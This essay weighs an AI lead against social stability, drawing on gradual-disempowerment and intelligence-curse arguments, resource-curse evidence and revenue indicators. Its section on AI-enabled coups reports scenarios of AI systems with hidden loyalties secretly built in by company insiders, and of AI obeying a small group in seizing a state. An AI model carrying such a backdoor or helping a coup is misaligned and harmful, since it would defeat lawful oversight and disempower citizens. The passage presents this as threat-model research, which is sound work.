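Emma Ashford reviewed *Unrivaled*, Beckley's book on the same subject, in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*. She points out that the shortcut doesn't include security costs. She also finds the book's more detailed accounts uneven, because they count domestic security in China's military spending but leave out what American states pay for the National Guard.

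Ashford's point about the shortcut is especially important for AI, because high output per head used to mean that most people could look after themselves, and AI could change that. If a government spends more on police and unemployment benefits while GDP and population stay the same, the country's score doesn't change. If AI raises GDP by 20 per cent with the same population, the score rises by 44 per cent, even if millions of people have lost their jobs and need support.

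Another reviewer, Mauro Gilli, warns that Beckley's forecast of lasting American dominance assumes no technological revolution. Beckley treats China's ageing population as a weakness, but if machines replace workers on a large scale, having fewer people of working age could become a strength. The United States, whose workforce Beckley expects to grow, would have more people to employ or support. Beckley also worries about a cycle in American politics in which deadlock reduces trust in government, politicians cut its resources, and its performance gets worse.

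### What counts as cancelling a lead

Joshua Shifrinson, the third reviewer, asks how much power a country needs to compete at all, given that the Soviet Union did so for decades with a much weaker economy. Lind (2024) examined this using a list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990. Many of them had only a quarter or a third of the leading country's GDP, and the Soviet Union had about 44 per cent at its peak. Lind concludes that China can already compete seriously with the United States and will remain able to, "barring domestic political upheaval".

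So a social shock could end the United States' advantage long before it made the country weak. Using the same rough GDP figures, American output would have to fall by about 70 per cent at market exchange rates, or about 40 per cent after adjusting for prices, to reach 44 per cent of China's. No peaceful disruption in a rich country has come close to a 70 per cent fall. The smaller losses that would cancel a seven-month lead would leave the United States one of the two strongest countries, but less able to get its way.

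### What analysts would need to estimate

To decide whether disruption has cancelled a lead, an analyst would need at least seven quantities.

| Quantity | What is known in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| How long the lead is | About seven months for publicly released models |
| How much AI adds to each country's output | Good studies of a few occupations, but mostly forecasts for whole economies |
| How much more the leader gains by being ahead | Very little, since it depends on how fast AI improves and how widely people use it |
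| What accidents and misuse cost | Estimates for single incidents, but no reliable national total |
| What a backlash costs | Estimates from past unrest and populism, but none for a backlash against AI |
| How likely AI is to cause such a backlash | Some evidence on attitudes and votes, but no reliable probability |
| How much of the shock the rival suffers too | Very little, partly because China publishes few figures on unrest |

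Even good estimates might not be precise enough. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 and harm of about 50, and an analyst can estimate each country's harm to within 5. The estimated difference in harm could then be wrong by as much as 10, while a country that suffers 5 per cent less harm gains an advantage of only 2.5. Analysts could detect a large difference in how well two societies cope with AI, but they would probably miss the small kind that decides Jackson's race.

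## When a state needs its people less

Unrest weakens a country because its government needs people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices. If AI and robots supplied most of this, a government might stay powerful abroad while its citizens were poor, angry or repressed. This is the most serious challenge to the view that stability matters more than an AI lead, because that view could be right about the past and present but become wrong once AI is capable enough.

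### How AI could loosen the ties

The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of the reason states serve their citizens. The state's dependence on its citizens may matter more. Governments that wanted skilled workers built schools, and governments that wanted motivated soldiers extended political rights. Even a dictator needs people to run the police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt.

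AI could weaken this dependence without anyone planning it. Firms replace workers because their competitors do. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages. Armies and police forces automate, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order. Officials use AI to write and apply laws that grow too complicated for citizens to follow. Each change may look like progress, with less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome "relative disempowerment" if people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and "absolute disempowerment" if they can no longer meet their basic needs.

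In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A school, for example, pays for itself because its pupils become taxpayers. If AI does the work those pupils would have grown up to do, parents may still want human teachers, but the state no longer earns anything by paying for them.

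In a hypothetical country, people produce 80 of a total output of 100, machines produce the other 20, and unrest would halve what people produce. Unrest would therefore reduce output by 40, so if 15 spent on welfare and wage protection would prevent it, even a selfish government will spend it. Once people produce only 20, unrest would reduce output by 10, less than the 15 needed to prevent it, and a government that cares only about its own power does better to tolerate it.

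International rivalry adds to the pressure. Suppose two countries each get an output of 100 from AI, and one spends 30 on its people while the other spends 5. When people worked, much of the 30 came back as higher output. If they don't work, the first country has 70 left for chips and weapons and its rival has 95. The first country would need an output of 125 to keep up. Drago and Laine expect this rivalry to discourage governments from taxing AI to pay everyone an income.

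Governments that answer to the public are historically unusual. *Is democracy a fad?* points out that nearly all states were dictatorships until the past couple of centuries, and that democracy in ancient Greece also lasted only a couple of centuries. If democracy spread because industrial economies needed a different kind of citizen, widespread automation could reverse the trend. But the essay's prediction is for the next several centuries, a much longer period than most forecasts of the AI race cover.

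### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

In the past, the need for soldiers has changed what governments do for their people. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that the big increases in taxes on the rich came with wars that put a large share of the population in uniform. Governments had not generally raised these taxes because inequality was high or because poorer people had won the vote. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. Campaigners argued that if the state conscripted young men, it should also conscript the wealth of people who stayed at home and profited from the war.

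Scheve and Stasavage, working with Massimiliano Onorato, studied 13 great powers and found that railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century. By the late twentieth century, missiles and other precision weapons had reduced the need for them.

Rich countries have therefore already lost one of the ties that Kulveit and colleagues describe. About 9 per cent of Americans were in the armed forces in 1945, compared with about 0.4 per cent now, and the top rate of income tax has fallen from 94 to 37 per cent, which fits the theory. But public social spending in the rich countries of the OECD rose from about 15 per cent of output in 1980 to about 21 per cent in 2022, partly because their populations aged. Votes may be enough to protect people whom the army doesn't need. Or governments may have kept spending because they still needed those people as workers and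 taxpayers, in which case the protection could end when AI replaces them.

### What oil states show

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that sells oil can pay its police without taxing anyone, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them. The resource curse is several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* lists them as more autocracy, weaker bureaucracies, more civil conflict and slower growth.

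The best-supported claim is that oil keeps autocracies in power. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that between 1960 and 2008 no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil harmed democracy. A minority of researchers think the pattern is a statistical illusion, perhaps because badly governed countries pump more oil. Ross answers that such countries attract less investment and so find and pump less oil, which would make oil's harm to democracy look smaller than it is.

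Ross finds no such agreement about democracies. Some studies conclude that oil makes them more stable, and others find no effect. Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. If AI income works like oil income, the evidence suggests it would help China's ruling party stay in power, but gives little indication of whether the United States would stop being a democracy.

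Oil doesn't always leave people poor, either. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources, and an autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue for taxing AI early, but it also includes Oman among the countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to believe given these figures.

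*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) attributes the difference to what rulers feared. Oman's rulers faced an organised rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used oil money to win people over. Worldwide, oil-rich states that faced a mass movement trying to take over the central government had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil-rich states without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because better schools don't satisfy people who want their own country. Eibl and Hertog didn't expect brief protests to have this effect either, since rulers can wait for them to end.

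An orderly population may get less from a rich autocrat than a population that can credibly threaten to overthrow him. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from the intelligence curse. A ruler who gives way can later return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare to last once it exists, partly because cutting it would give opponents a cause to unite around, but that reason holds only while opponents can still organise.

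AI could make the resource curse worse than oil does, because it keeps improving while oil runs out, and because it might replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs. But governments get oil money easily because they usually own the oil underground. In the United States, private companies own the AI, so the government would get the income only by taxing them or buying shares. Companies that no longer needed workers or many ordinary customers might become independent of the public before the government did.

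### Seizing power with obedient AI

Disempowerment could also be sudden. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

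Today a coup needs the cooperation of many people. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, commanders didn't carry out orders to drag members out of parliament, according to their later testimony. Parliament voted the decree down within hours. Davidson told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that officials can also delay or question an order that may be illegal, whereas developers could program AI for "complete obedience". Davidson therefore wants any AI that replaces officials to be able to refuse some instructions.

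A coup in the leading country would not necessarily weaken it abroad. Plotters could overrule companies that wanted to sell technology abroad, and Davidson adds in an essay for Forethought that obedient AI would strengthen their control by automating the government and much of the economy. The country's AI lead would grow, and its government would have more strategic advantage, but most of its citizens might have been better off in a weaker democracy. "The country wins" can mean that its government gets its way or that its people live well. For most of the past century, these have tended to go together in rich countries, and people who favor racing for an AI lead usually assume that they still will.

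### What leverage people would keep

AI needs data centres, power lines and factories, which people can disrupt through strikes or sabotage. In the earlier example, people produced 20, machines produced 80, and unrest cost 10. If unrest also stopped a tenth of the machines' output, it would cost 18, and the government would again do better to spend 15 on preventing it. If machines produced all 100, unrest would have to stop at least 15 per cent of their output to justify that spending.

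When a state relies on AI, very few people may be able to put pressure on it by striking. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), Timothy Mitchell argues that miners and railway workers won political rights partly because they could cut off the coal that everyone depended on. Oil was harder to stop because it flows through pipelines and takes fewer workers. A finished data centre also needs few workers, so a government could pay its technicians and the power-station crews well and ignore everyone else. More people could carry out sabotage, but it can turn the public against them and give a government an excuse for repression.

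Opponents can delay new data centres more easily than they can shut down old ones. Davidson told Gultasli that people can see a data centre going up and object to it, but a company could rapidly improve its software on chips it already has without outsiders knowing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Public resistance could interrupt that progress, and it would work best while AI still needed many new data centres.

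Rulers also have to worry about their allies. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. AI soldiers would protect a ruler from mutinous officers, but the people who train and maintain those soldiers would become the new insiders. They could split into factions, particularly if several companies or agencies controlled different systems.

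States may still need manual workers, because robots could lag behind software for years. Most manual workers are abroad, though, so an American government might come to depend more on foreign factory workers than on graduates at home. Those graduates would still have votes, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to elect governments, regulate AI and redistribute what it earns. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on what to pass and even on what the law is. Votes have protected people with little economic value, such as pensioners, but states have always depended on pensioners' working relatives.

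### The value of stability during the change

A state must get through a period when it badly needs its people's consent before it can do without them. Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so automation can strain their budgets even as it makes the country richer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 per cent but shifts income towards lightly taxed capital. If public services expand with demand, automating more of the public sector makes the budget problem worse in all but two member states. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

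Suppose workers earn 60 and pay 40 per cent in tax, while owners earn 40 and pay 20 per cent. The state collects 32. Automation then raises output from 100 to 112, with 50 going to workers and 62 to owners. The state now collects 32.4, so its revenue has risen by about 1 per cent while output has risen by 12 per cent. To pay for more services, it has to tax owners more, which requires new laws and a government strong enough to enforce them. If foreigners own the new machines, some of the income may escape tax.

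Stability may therefore become more valuable to a government as AI improves, and lose value only after machines can replace most workers, soldiers and officials. A country could fail during this change, when it has many unemployed people and still needs their cooperation. How long that period lasts depends on how fast AI and robots develop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that human decisions won't speed up along with technology. It compares a century of progress in ten years to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also argues that power-sharing agreements are feasible only if made before an intelligence explosion. Citizens who want a guaranteed share of what AI earns have the same reason to secure it early, while governments still need them.

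Several signs would show that a state was coming to need its people less.

| What the state gets from people | Sign that it needs them less |
|---|---|
| Money | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, and total revenue keeps rising |
| Work | Large strikes hardly reduce output |
| Force | The army and police employ far fewer people but can still control as many |
| Administration | Orders take effect without passing through anyone who could refuse |
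| Consent | The government cuts schools and benefits despite unrest, and loses neither revenue nor power |

Drago and Laine propose watching where a state's revenue comes from. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. The US federal government took about 11 per cent of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2024 and about 84 per cent from income and payroll taxes on individuals. Even a large shift towards corporate taxes would be weak evidence on its own, because Norway has made one and still serves its citizens well. A fall in the number of people needed to use force would be more worrying, because people can refuse orders. The United States still has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and China about 2 million.
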